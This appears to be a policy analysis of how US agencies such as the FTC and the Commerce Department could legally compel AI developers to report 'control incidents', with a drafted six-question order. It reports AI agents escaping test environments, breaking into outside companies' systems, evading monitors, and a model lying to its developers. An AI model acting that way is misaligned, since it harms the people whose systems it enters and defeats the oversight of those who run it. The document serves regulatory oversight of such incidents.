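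The statute also favours the FTC, because its threshold is "ten or more persons" and five recipients fall below it. Since 2024 federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so OMB's presumption would carry less weight in court than it once did. The FTC's study of pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans, is a useful precedent. In 2022 the FTC sent special report orders to the six largest, which handled nearly 95% of US prescriptions. It added three affiliated buying groups the next year, for a total of nine. None of them appears to have defeated an order by citing the Paperwork Reduction Act.

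The nine-company route would therefore probably survive a challenge. Mechanick (2025) points out in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* that challenges of any kind are rare. But if the FTC lost, a developer could refuse to answer without penalty, and the agency would have to start again with a 60-day notice. The agency could guard against that delay by publishing the notice on the day it sends the orders.

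Covering only a few companies does not exempt a standing reporting order from Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) clearance if the agency issues it as a regulation. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, in *Can one conduct a data collection without PRA approval*, tells its staff to treat a rule as general unless there could never be ten respondents. The 2024 proposal for quarterly AI reports needed clearance even though the Commerce Department thought it might cover no companies.

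### Faster routes and the power to override

An agency can ask OIRA for emergency approval if the information is essential to its mission and cannot wait for the usual procedure. It must also show that delay would probably cause public harm, that something unanticipated has happened, or that the usual procedure would disrupt the collection or cause it to miss a legal deadline. Emergency approval lasts up to 180 days under the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents*. The regulation still has the old 90-day limit, which Congress replaced in 1996.

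A breakout by an AI agent would qualify as an unanticipated event more easily than the rise in the bitcoin price that EIA relied on for its survey of miners. The argument would weaken each month, though. An agency that waited until 2027 to claim an emergency over the July 2026 break-ins would have trouble explaining why it could not have used the ordinary procedure. An agency should also start the ordinary notices as soon as it gets emergency approval, because the approval's 180 days leave little time to spare.

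The Bureau of Industry and Security can also use what Mechanick describes as a "generic" clearance, under which OIRA approves a plan for many similar surveys and then reviews each questionnaire within ten business days. The bureau's standing clearance for industrial base surveys seems to work this way, which would explain how it questioned AI developers within three months of President Biden's order.

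An investigation is exempt once the agency has opened a case file on a particular party. The exemption therefore covers the FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Except in antitrust investigations, it does not cover a general inquiry into an industry. If the FTC sent the same consumer protection demand to a dozen developers without opening a case on any of them, it could not count on the exemption.

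Independent commissions such as the FTC can also void an OMB rejection by majority vote. The FTC would have to explain its vote, and OMB would then have to issue a control number. The Commerce Department, EIA and NHTSA cannot do this. The power dates from the 1980 act. In the 1970s critics blamed White House review for slow FTC investigations of the oil industry, so Congress moved review of the commissions' forms to GAO, although Mechanick notes that the FTC itself did not think the old review had slowed it much. The 1980 act returned that review to OMB but let the commissions override it.

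The override is still in the statute, which an executive order cannot repeal, but President Trump's order of February 2025 has made it harder to use. The order requires the heads of independent agencies to coordinate their policies with the White House, gives OMB a role in supervising their spending, and makes the president's and the attorney general's legal interpretations binding on their staff. A month later Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. The remaining commissioners would risk their jobs by voting against OMB, which also supervises their budget. The override is therefore a weak safeguard for an AI study that the White House opposes. Sending nine orders avoids a formal vote against OMB, although Ferguson would still be expected to consult the White House.

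### Who may see the answers

Several laws restrict who can read the companies' answers. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and loss of the job.

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anybody request federal records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company no longer has to prove that release would cause substantial competitive harm, but it generally must show that it keeps the information private. Model designs, training data and chip counts would easily qualify. Information about an embarrassing incident might not, because the federal appeals court in Washington held in 2023 that information is not commercial just because its release would hurt a company's business. An agency might therefore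 have to release the date and outcome of a breakout while withholding the technical details.

Congress went further for FTC demands and exempted the material from public records requests altogether. If a company marks its answers to a special report order as confidential and the FTC disagrees, the agency must give the company ten days' notice before releasing them, which leaves time to sue. None of these protections keeps the answers from Congress, which can ask the FTC for them.

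| Answers to | What the public may see | Whether federal AI evaluators may see them |
|---|---|---|
| Special report order | Totals and anonymous findings | Probably only with the company's consent, or while working for the FTC |
| Civil investigative demand | Usually only what emerges in a case | Same |
| Industrial base survey | Little, unless the under secretary finds that national defense requires disclosure | Probably, if they help run the survey |
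| Census Bureau survey | Totals that identify nobody | Totals only |

The federal government's main AI evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department set up within NIST in 2025. They would be the best people to read a developer's test results, but the FTC could not simply send them its files. It may share confidential material with law enforcement agencies that promise to use it only for law enforcement, and CAISI enforces no laws. The easiest solution is to get the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models, so they might allow its staff to see related answers. Otherwise the FTC could probably borrow a few evaluators, who would work under its confidentiality rules and could not take the files back to NIST.

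The Commerce Department is better placed because CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security both belong to it. Section 705 has no explicit exception for sharing within the department, but the bureau often runs its surveys with other agencies. It could make CAISI a partner from the start, so that the evaluators read the answers as part of the study, and it should name CAISI in the survey letter. Clearance favours this arrangement, because OIRA refuses to approve a promise of confidentiality that unnecessarily prevents agencies from sharing data for compatible confidential uses.

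### Storing dangerous answers

Confidentiality rules punish employees who leak, but they do not stop hackers. In October 2026 a hacktivist group claimed to have taken personnel records from the Department of Homeland Security. A file of working attacks collected from several developers would be a more attractive target, and a developer could reasonably ask why the government needs its own copy.

An agency often does not need its own copies of transcripts. It can first ask for an index with dates, models and outcomes, then choose a sample and read it on the developer's premises. Section 705 allows the Commerce Department to inspect a company's records. The paperwork regulation generally does not count an official's direct observations as information, so a visit would need no clearance unless the official brought a standard questionnaire. If staff do need copies, they can ask the company to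 remove the working parts of an attack and keep the original under a preservation order. The commerce secretary can also classify information that the government controls if its release would damage national security. The FTC has no classification power of its own.

Inspection leaves the originals with the company under investigation. An official should at least require a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anybody alters the contents. The company could then keep the transcripts but could not edit them unnoticed. The fingerprints would not reveal a transcript the company had left out of the index.

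### Who would read them

The FTC had about 1,300 employees in early 2025, when Ferguson told Congress that he planned to cut the number to about 1,100. They handle mergers, fraud, privacy and most other consumer matters in the country. NHTSA allows an analyst 15 minutes to screen a crash report. At that speed, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged would take about 2.3 million hours, or roughly a year of work for the FTC's entire planned staff.

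Nobody would read them all by hand, so Anthropic had Claude do it. An agency could do the same with a different developer's model and have people check a random sample of its judgments. The agency would still need engineers who could tell when the model was wrong. It also has to show OIRA that it can process whatever it collects, so a staff shortage can be an obstacle to clearance.

The Commerce Department's resources are also modest. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security about $235 million, roughly 23% more than the year before, but most of the bureau's work is export control. Congress allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and NIST was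 analysing only some newly reported software vulnerabilities because of smaller budgets and staffs. Neither agency looks ready for a large stream of incident reports from AI developers.

### Candid reports and complete ones

The administration has relied on liability and also tried to relax it. In October, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, would rather hold developers responsible under existing law than write new rules. A month later, officials were advising agencies to limit liability so that companies would report more.

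Fear of liability does not explain most of the gaps in the 2026 record. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach from the victim, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in. Fear is a reasonable explanation when a company stays silent, especially as Eastland found that nobody has settled whether the developer or the user is responsible for what an agent does. Immunity can persuade a company to reveal what it knows, but only a required search or an outside check would make it look for what it has missed.

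Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported this way. The system has collected a huge number of frank accounts, but NASA warns against using them to estimate how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report. An AI regulator could likewise learn from voluntary reports how an escape happens, but it would need compulsory ones to learn whether escapes were becoming more common.

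The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides a partial test of whether legal protection affects sharing. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. This is one person's impression, and companies that share threat data mostly report other people's attacks and would probably be more cautious about reporting their own.

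The act expires on 11 December 2026, the same day as Section 705 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long extension without an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies over speech. A House committee has unanimously approved a renewal to 2035, but Roll Call reported in October that the full House had not voted on it.

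Renewal would help AI developers only a little. The act protects only the sharing of a threat indicator, so a company whose agent broke into a hospital could report the method and still be sued over the break-in. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI, but he wants Congress to add new ones, such as for distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model by training another on its answers. A developer could probably use the act to report a software flaw that its agent had exploited, but a test in which a model lied to its developers without attacking anything would be much harder to fit under the definitions.

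## Defending an order in court

A developer can refuse to answer and make the agency persuade a judge. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and it later told them to report in detail how they were complying. Morton Salt and another producer refused. The government sued for the reports and daily fines, lost in the lower courts, and won in the Supreme Court without a dissent.

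Under Justice Robert Jackson's test, a court should enforce an order if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency needs no evidence of wrongdoing. Jackson compared its power to a grand jury's, which can investigate just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. He also held that the FTC could use Section 6(b) to check on particular companies as well as to study an industry. He said a company that finds an order excessive should ask the Commission for better terms and put its difficulties on record before going to court.

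Courts have applied this test to many other agencies, so it would probably govern a dispute over an industrial base survey too. A judge usually decides on the written arguments, without a trial, and the company cannot use the hearing to prove that it did nothing wrong. Few orders fail for vagueness, but a developer's lawyers could argue that a request for "any serious safety incidents" is too vague because it doesn't make clear which incidents it covers.

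### When a company can sue first

A company normally has to wait until the government tries to enforce an order before challenging it in court. In the 1920s the FTC ordered coal and steel companies to file monthly reports, and the companies sued to block the orders. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Claire Furnace* (1927) that they would not be harmed until the government acted to enforce the orders, and could raise every objection then. The same reasoning applies to a civil investigative demand, because a company faces no penalty for ignoring one until a judge has ordered it to answer.

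It fits a special report order less well, because the daily fine can start before any judge has looked at the order. A developer could argue that it should not have to accumulate penalties to get a hearing. But a judge may think the developer can afford to wait when the fine is $698 a day. The cryptocurrency miners faced far larger fines when they persuaded a Texas judge to intervene early.

Another exception covers demands that cause harm as soon as they are received. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a nonprofit, for information about its donors. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the subpoena had already injured the group by discouraging donors, although no court had enforced it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's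 Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the ruling a potentially powerful tool for anyone who receives a government demand. Americans for Prosperity Foundation cites *Axon v. FTC* (2023) as further support, because it let companies bring constitutional objections to the FTC's structure directly to a district court.

These rulings probably help evaluators more than developers. A developer's main injury is legal expense, which courts treat as an ordinary cost of being regulated. If the FTC demanded METR's files and developers stopped showing METR their transcripts as a result, METR would lose working relationships that its published research depends on. But it would still have to persuade a judge that a contract to test software deserves the same protection as a donor's wish for privacy.

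### Burden and secrecy

Anthropic could argue that the order is too burdensome because preparing 481 million transcripts for a government lawyer would occupy the engineers who keep its models under control.

A company challenging an order as too burdensome would have to show that complying would seriously disrupt its normal operations, as the companies in the Line of Business litigation had to. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson applied that standard in March 2026 to the American Academy of Pediatrics, a doctors' association that the FTC was investigating over claims about gender treatment for minors. The association's technology chief had sworn that the searches would be "extremely laborious" but had not estimated the hours, and Ferguson rejected the objection for lack of evidence. He was judging his own agency's demand, but the court decisions he relied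 on do require proof of disruption. FTC staff had also offered more time and limited several requests to documents from 2015 onwards, which made the demand easier to defend.

A frontier developer would almost certainly fail to persuade a court that an order was too burdensome if the agency asked for an index and a sample of its transcripts. If the agency demanded every transcript within 30 days, a judge would be more likely to spread out the deliveries or narrow the request than to cancel it. An evaluator with a few dozen staff would have a better argument about burden than a company that spends billions on chips.

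Developers would also object that their answers contain trade secrets. Their best precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that a company's confidential data can be property under the Constitution. If the government promises to keep such data secret and then reveals it, it may owe compensation. The ruling lets a company seek compensation after disclosure but gives it no right to withhold the data. Courts recognise no absolute privilege for trade secrets, and they usually order companies to produce them under conditions, such as a list of permitted readers or notice before any release.

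xAI tested a stronger version of the argument against a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had described its secrets too generally. If a company cannot stop publication on that basis, it has little chance of stopping a confidential filing.

### Nonprofit evaluators

METR could object that it is a nonprofit, as the American Academy of Pediatrics did. Ferguson replied that any legal entity can receive a civil investigative demand, and that an agency may investigate whether it has jurisdiction over an organisation before it has to prove that it does. A judge would probably accept both replies.

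Media Matters made the same objection to an FTC demand, but the courts blocked the demand on free speech grounds without ruling on that objection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

The answer is different for a special report order because Section 6(b) covers "persons, partnerships, and corporations" and does not mention other legal entities. The FTC might argue that METR, a nonprofit, is a "person", but that reading would make the act's requirement that a corporation do business for profit nearly pointless. METR would probably win a challenge to the order, though the Commerce Department could still survey it.

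### Whether old statutes reach AI

A developer's broadest argument is that Congress never gave any agency the job of overseeing AI safety. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim power over a question of great economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. In February 2026, it held that a 1977 emergency law did not let President Trump impose tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. A developer would add that Congress has debated AI for years without creating a general duty to report incidents, so an agency should not create one from a law passed in 1914 or 1950.

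The agency would answer that it is only asking questions. The climate rule in *West Virginia* would have changed how the country generates electricity, whereas a developer that files a report can go on training and selling the same models. Section 6(b) also explicitly authorises questions about companies' "conduct" and "practices", so the agency can point to the text even if a judge does not defer to its interpretation. In his order on the pediatricians, Ferguson quoted a 1977 appeals court ruling that the FTC's investigative power under Section 6 "reaches further" than its power to regulate.

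The FTC would very probably win this argument over a single special report order. An investigation is easier to challenge because it has to concern a possible violation, and Jung (2026) points out in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that the agency polices business practices and has no authority over publishing. A demand about the opinions a chatbot expresses could therefore fail, but one about whether a company's test environment was sealed, as its sales material promised, should hold up.

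The Commerce Department's authority is less certain if it surveys developers about the behaviour of models that no defense supplier uses, as the dispute over Section 705 showed. An order requiring developers to report every control incident within days would be the most vulnerable in court under either statute, because it would most resemble a permanent safety regulation. NHTSA's crash order has survived for five years, but Congress had already put that agency in charge of vehicle safety.

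### Speech and silence

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, and companies have used it successfully against California. A California law required social media companies to give the state reports, for publication, on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

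Companies usually answer a federal information order confidentially, and an agency would stress that difference. The FTC publishes its studies in its own name and combines the companies' data, so no company has to make a public statement. Even so, confidentiality is not a complete defense. Weeks before the X ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online services assess whether new features might expose children to harmful content. The state's attorney general could demand the assessments but had to keep them private. The judges found that the First Amendment still applied, because a company still had to write down an opinion about content.

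Those cases suggest that it is safest to ask for facts or existing documents. An order could ask how many times an agent left its test environment, or request last year's risk assessments, which would not require anyone to write a new one. An order to explain whether a model's political answers are good for society would invite the objection that succeeded in California. Courts have been more tolerant of requirements to disclose plain facts about a business. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended, during an appeal, a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks, but it let a companion law on emissions figures go ahead. The court did not explain the difference, though emissions figures are easier to treat as plain fact.

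Developers might go further and claim that training a model is itself protected expression. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF make that argument in their *Comments* (2026). They compare a developer's choices to those of social media platforms, whose selection of posts the Supreme Court treated as expression in 2024. Yet they accept that the FTC keeps "ample authority" over AI companies' data practices, security claims and marketing. Most questions about breakouts fall into those areas.

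When the previous Commission referred a complaint about Snap's AI chatbot to the Justice Department, Ferguson wrote in dissent that its use of the FTC Act was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment" (Moriarty 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). A developer could quote this against an FTC lawsuit over what a chatbot says, but it would be a weak answer to questions about whether an agent entered somebody else's server.

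An agency should probably not ask METR who funds it. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities disclose their major donors to the state, even though the state had promised to keep the names confidential. A judge who objected to such a question would normally remove it and enforce the rest of the order.

### Media Matters against the Commission

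Recipients have had more success attacking the FTC's motives. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors the media, reported that X had shown large companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts and that its owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. X sued Media Matters, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records. Federal judges blocked both demands, finding that they were probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

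On 20 May 2025 the FTC, by then under Ferguson, sent Media Matters its own demand as part of an investigation into whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain platforms. The sixteen-page demand asked for twenty categories of material, including how Media Matters evaluated news sources, its communications with other monitoring groups, and its budgets. It omitted the description of the suspected violation that the law requires. Media Matters sued in June, the Commission refused in July to withdraw the demand, and on 15 August Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand.

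The FTC asked an appeals court to lift the block while it appealed. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) refused by two votes to one. The majority thought that several facts together supported a finding of retaliation:

- the demand followed two years of lawsuits and state investigations aimed at the group;
- it reached deep into editorial decisions and did not explain its purpose;
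- Ferguson, while seeking the chairmanship, had talked of standing up to "the radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts;
- he had hired senior staff who had publicly attacked the group, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth".

Judge Justin Walker, dissenting, pointed out that the article was a year and a half old, that it did not mention the FTC, and that sixteen other organisations had received demands in the same inquiry. The majority described the facts as "presumably unique" and warned that Media Matters would face "daunting legal hurdles" at trial, including the presumption that officials act in good faith.

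The case never went to trial. In April 2026 the appeals judges questioned the FTC's lawyer sharply, according to Media Matters (2026). In a later update, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025) reports that the FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April and told the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. The same day, the FTC dropped similar demands to two media-rating services, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. NewsGuard had already handed over more than 41,000 pages. Media Matters ended its case on 4 May, after the FTC confirmed that the group was not a target and promised never to send it a substantially similar demand. The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether the FTC had retaliated, and its order of October 2025 remains its only detailed opinion in the case.

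In that order, the D.C. Circuit thought it unlikely that the general ten-year resolution the FTC had attached to its demand could replace a description of the suspected violation. This matters to AI developers whatever the FTC's motive, because its 2023 resolution on AI is similar.

### Fighting on after a win

Medical groups used the same argument in 2026. On 7 May Judge James Boasberg blocked the FTC's demands to the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), finding that both were likely to prove retaliation for their support of gender-affirming care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). Two weeks later, the judge in the American Academy of Pediatrics' case was less sympathetic. He wondered whether it would set a bad precedent to call a demand retaliatory just because officials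 had issued a critical policy statement, according to Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The FTC withdrew its demand to the academy on 22 June, before he ruled.

A recipient that defeats an agency's demand may still face a lawsuit from that agency. The FTC withdrew its demand to WPATH, then joined several states in suing the group in Texas over many of the same statements. On 10 July, Boasberg refused to stop the Texas case. *DDC won't protect World Professional Association for Transgender Health against FTC/WD Tex* (2026) explains that his earlier ruling protected the group only from the demand, so the FTC might still obtain the same records as evidence in the lawsuit.

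Courts disagree about whether a retaliatory investigation violates the Constitution, so the location of a case matters. In his order on the pediatricians, Ferguson cited an Eleventh Circuit ruling that it does not, along with doubts from several other appeals courts. The FTC can ask a court to enforce a civil investigative demand wherever the recipient does business, which for a frontier developer is everywhere in the country. A developer could try to get a friendlier court by suing first in Washington or California, but it would have to show the kind of early injury that lets a company sue.

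Anthropic would have the best retaliation case of any developer. It has clashed publicly with the administration over safeguards and military uses of its models. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating the company as a supply-chain risk, finding that the Pentagon was probably punishing it for its public position. But to defeat the FTC's demand, Anthropic would have to show that the agency would not have sent the demand without a retaliatory motive. The FTC has an obvious other reason, because Anthropic had reported that its models broke into real companies' systems. OpenAI, which had its own breakouts, received a similar demand on the same day. On the public evidence, the FTC would probably win unless its questions turned out to concern Anthropic's policy views or advocacy.

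### Commissioners the President can dismiss

Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, one of the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, in March 2025 without accusing her of misconduct. The law protected commissioners from removal without cause, and the Supreme Court had upheld it in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

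Under the ruling, the White House can have the FTC ask about testing and incidents while the Commerce Department asks about compute, and it can settle disputes over which agency does what. Companies can no longer argue that the FTC is unconstitutional because its commissioners answer to nobody. However, the president can also cancel an FTC study.

The ruling also gives recipients a new way to attack an order. When commissioners were independent, a company that complained of White House hostility had to show that the hostility had influenced them. Now its lawyers can argue that the President's remarks about the company come from the person in charge of the agency. Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, notes that without a commissioner from the opposing party, nobody inside the agency can criticise a decision or vouch for it.

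On 1 July, two days after the decision, the FTC published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, which both sides could use as evidence. A company could be breaking the law against deception if it secretly steered its model towards ideological aims that users did not ask for, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Ordinary mistakes by a model would not count, and a company could protect itself with a prominent disclosure.

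A developer alleging bad motive would start with the statement's origin, a December 2025 executive order in which Trump directed the FTC to write it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF argue that this origin and the statement's hostile references to "equity" show that the government is targeting one set of political views. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* counted more than half a dozen references to Anthropic in the statement's footnotes, many as examples of bias. The statement does not mention Musk or his company xAI, although Musk has publicly admitted intervening when he disliked answers from its Grok model.

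The timing helps Anthropic a little. The FTC opened its investigation before the Hugging Face breach was public, and Anthropic's lawyers could ask what prompted it. The FTC would reply that it sent the demands in October, after both companies had admitted to break-ins.

Moriarty provides some support for the agency. He finds the statement's legal reasoning much narrower than its tone, because it concerns what companies claim about their models and does not make a liberal answer illegal in itself. The FTC also published the statement almost four months late and barely argued the point the White House most wanted, that federal law overrides state AI laws. The agency therefore seems to be exercising some independent legal judgment. Moriarty's reading also helps the FTC on breakouts, since the same theory of implied promises could cover an expectation that users' data is secure. That theory may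 not survive in court, because the Commission warned in a 1984 case, *International Harvester*, against treating mere silence as deception.

The statement would probably not defeat a factual demand about security incidents, especially given the doubts the judge expressed in the pediatricians' case. It would matter much more if the FTC asked Anthropic how it chose its models' values. Political control is therefore a smaller legal risk if the FTC sends every frontier developer the same questionnaire than if it singles out one company the President has criticised. Ferguson's chatbot study took the safer course and included xAI. If the FTC has sent xAI no demand in the current investigation, Anthropic's lawyers would ask why.

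## Matching the data to the powers, with a worked order

A questionnaire that goes to every frontier developer is easier to defend than a demand aimed at one company, but officials still have to choose a power that reaches the records they want. In the table below, "reachable" means an agency would probably win if a developer refused. "Arguable" means the developer would have a serious objection, or officials would get only part of what they wanted. The column for industrial base surveys assumes that Congress extends Section 705 past 11 December 2026.

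| Data | Special report order | Civil investigative demand | Industrial base survey | Statistical survey | Safety regulator's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation summaries | Reachable: testing is a business practice | Reachable: if they bear on the suspected violation | Reachable: for models in defense use | Out of reach: regulators would see only totals | Arguable: only for models inside regulated products |
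| Raw evaluation records | Reachable: as existing documents | Reachable: investigators routinely demand documents | Arguable: bulk transcripts need a defense reason | Out of reach: transcripts are not statistics | Arguable: only for models inside regulated products |
| Control incidents | Reachable: past incidents, released model or not | Reachable: if they bear on the suspected violation | Arguable: hard to justify for research models | Arguable: a count among businesses that use AI | Arguable: only where the agent runs a regulated product |
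| Near-misses | Reachable: best as counts | Arguable: nobody was hurt | Arguable: only as evidence of reliability | Out of reach: too few developers to publish a total | Arguable: the FDA requires some reports, NHTSA none |
| Training compute | Reachable: two developers have answered similar questions | Arguable: rarely bears on a consumer violation | Reachable: it measures industrial capacity | Arguable: electricity use gives an upper limit | Out of reach: no link to a product's safety |
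| Cluster capacity | Reachable: a matter of business organisation | Arguable: mainly in an antitrust case | Reachable: it measures industrial capacity | Arguable: totals only, and a few owners dominate them | Out of reach: no link to a product's safety |

### Unreleased models and other hard cases

Incidents in unreleased models are the hardest to match to an existing power. Nobody has bought such a model, so no customer has relied on it, no defense supplier has installed it, and no safety regulator has a product to regulate. This gap is large, because the Hugging Face breach and one of Anthropic's four break-ins each involved an unreleased model.

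The special report order is the best tool for these incidents because Section 6(b) covers a company's practices whether or not they lead to sales. A civil investigative demand would reach them most easily through the company's statements to customers about testing.

A developer might also avoid reporting an incident that happened while somebody else was testing its model. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. The federal guidance on control incidents refers to limits that "the operator" imposed, so Google could argue that the laboratory was the operator and was responsible for reporting the incident. An order should therefore cover every model the recipient developed, no matter who was running it.

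A civil investigative demand only arguably covers near-misses, but records of them can still help test a company's claims. For example, a log of 40 blocked escapes would suggest both that the monitor works and that the agents keep trying to escape.

Safety regulators' powers cover slightly more AI incidents than the breakouts of 2026 suggest. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA counts unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised control of physical equipment as possible control incidents. If an agent did either at a bank or in a car, the company using it might already have to tell a regulator.

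### Six questions for nine developers

Suppose the FTC wants a record of every control incident in 2026, with the related evaluation records, from nine developers. It could choose the six companies that signed the White House accord, Microsoft and Amazon, and one smaller laboratory. The commissioners' resolution would describe a study of how companies protect people's data when they test and use AI agents, and whether their public claims about those protections are accurate. The order would begin with a definition:

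> A control incident is an event in 2026 in which an AI agent running any model you developed did something its operator had not specifically directed, and by doing so reached a system outside its assigned environment, sent information to an outsider, moved money or equipment, or got around a restriction or monitor. This includes incidents involving unreleased models or agents run by other organisations.

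The questions could then be fairly short:

> 1. List each model version that ran as an agent in 2026, with the number of runs in training, in evaluation and in internal use.
> 2. State which transcripts you searched for control incidents, how you searched them, and how many you did not search or no longer hold.
> 3. Give the number of control incidents in each month, by type of action and method of discovery. Give the same figures for attempts that a person or a monitor stopped.
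> 4. For each control incident that affected a person, organisation or system outside your company, state the model version, who was running the agent, its instructions, and the harm. Give the dates when the incident happened, when someone recognised it, and when you told each affected party.
> 5. For each incident in answer 4, supply the results of every earlier test of that model for similar behaviour, the number of runs you started and the number you excluded, and the documents approving the model's further use. If you ran no such test, say so.
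> 6. Supply an index of the transcripts of those incidents, and of 1,000 alerts chosen at random from those your reviewers dismissed. Include a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. Keep the originals, and produce within 30 days any that FTC staff select.

Question 3 is limited to counts because full descriptions would be too much work for everyone involved. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If there were 20,000, and each description took the two hours that NHTSA allows for a crash report, the companies would need 40,000 hours, eight times what the Commerce Department expected its whole AI reporting scheme to take in a year.

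Counts should be reported with the number of runs. Mills noted that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not solve any other way. At that rate, a company that ran the test 200,000 times would record 3,000 attempts, and one that ran it 2,000 times would record 30. Without the answer to question 1, the company that tested more would look 100 times worse.

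Staff can use the dismissed alerts in question 6 to check the company's own search. A random sample of all transcripts would be almost useless for this, since Anthropic found four break-ins among roughly 481 million transcripts. Staff are more likely to find a mistake among cases that a monitor flagged and a reviewer dismissed.

### Choosing the power and settling the terms

The special report order suits this job because the FTC can send it to all nine companies without suspecting any of them of a violation, and can then compare answers identified by company. A civil investigative demand would require the FTC to describe a suspected violation by someone, which it may not be able to do for the seven companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. An industrial base survey belongs to the Commerce Department and would be weakest on unreleased models. A statistical survey would hide the companies'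 names from the officials who needed them. No safety regulator has authority over AI agents in general, and even if one did, a standing reporting order would capture only future incidents.

The main drawback is that OpenAI and Anthropic would answer cautiously, because the FTC can use what it learns in such a study to open or support investigations (Claims Journal, 2025). The agency could reduce this problem by letting both companies refer to documents they have already produced, which would also save them work.

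Sending the order to nine companies keeps it below the ten-person threshold for paperwork clearance, provided each order tells the company not to pass the questions to affiliates. The FTC should still publish a 60-day notice on the same day, in case a court decides that the nine make up most of the industry.

The chatbot companies had 45 days to answer, which is a reasonable deadline for the written answers here. Engineers would need longer to prepare transcripts, so staff should choose those after reading the index. If staff picked 40 from each of the nine companies and spent six hours on each with help from an AI model, the work would take about 2,160 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Six hours is an assumption and may be low, because the transcripts of Anthropic's break-ins each cover 10 to 34 hours of activity.

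FTC staff and evaluators borrowed from CAISI should go to the company's offices to read transcripts that contain working attacks. The FTC's confidentiality rules would cover the answers, but with nine recipients, readers of the report could easily guess which company had the most incidents even if the answers were anonymised. Staff could ask each company in advance for permission to publish its incident counts.

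### What it would cost

The cost is the number of companies times the hours per company times the hourly rate. The low estimate uses published figures. The Commerce Department's 2024 Federal Register notice implies 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and NHTSA's crash-reporting figures imply about $125 an hour. The high estimate rests mostly on assumptions.

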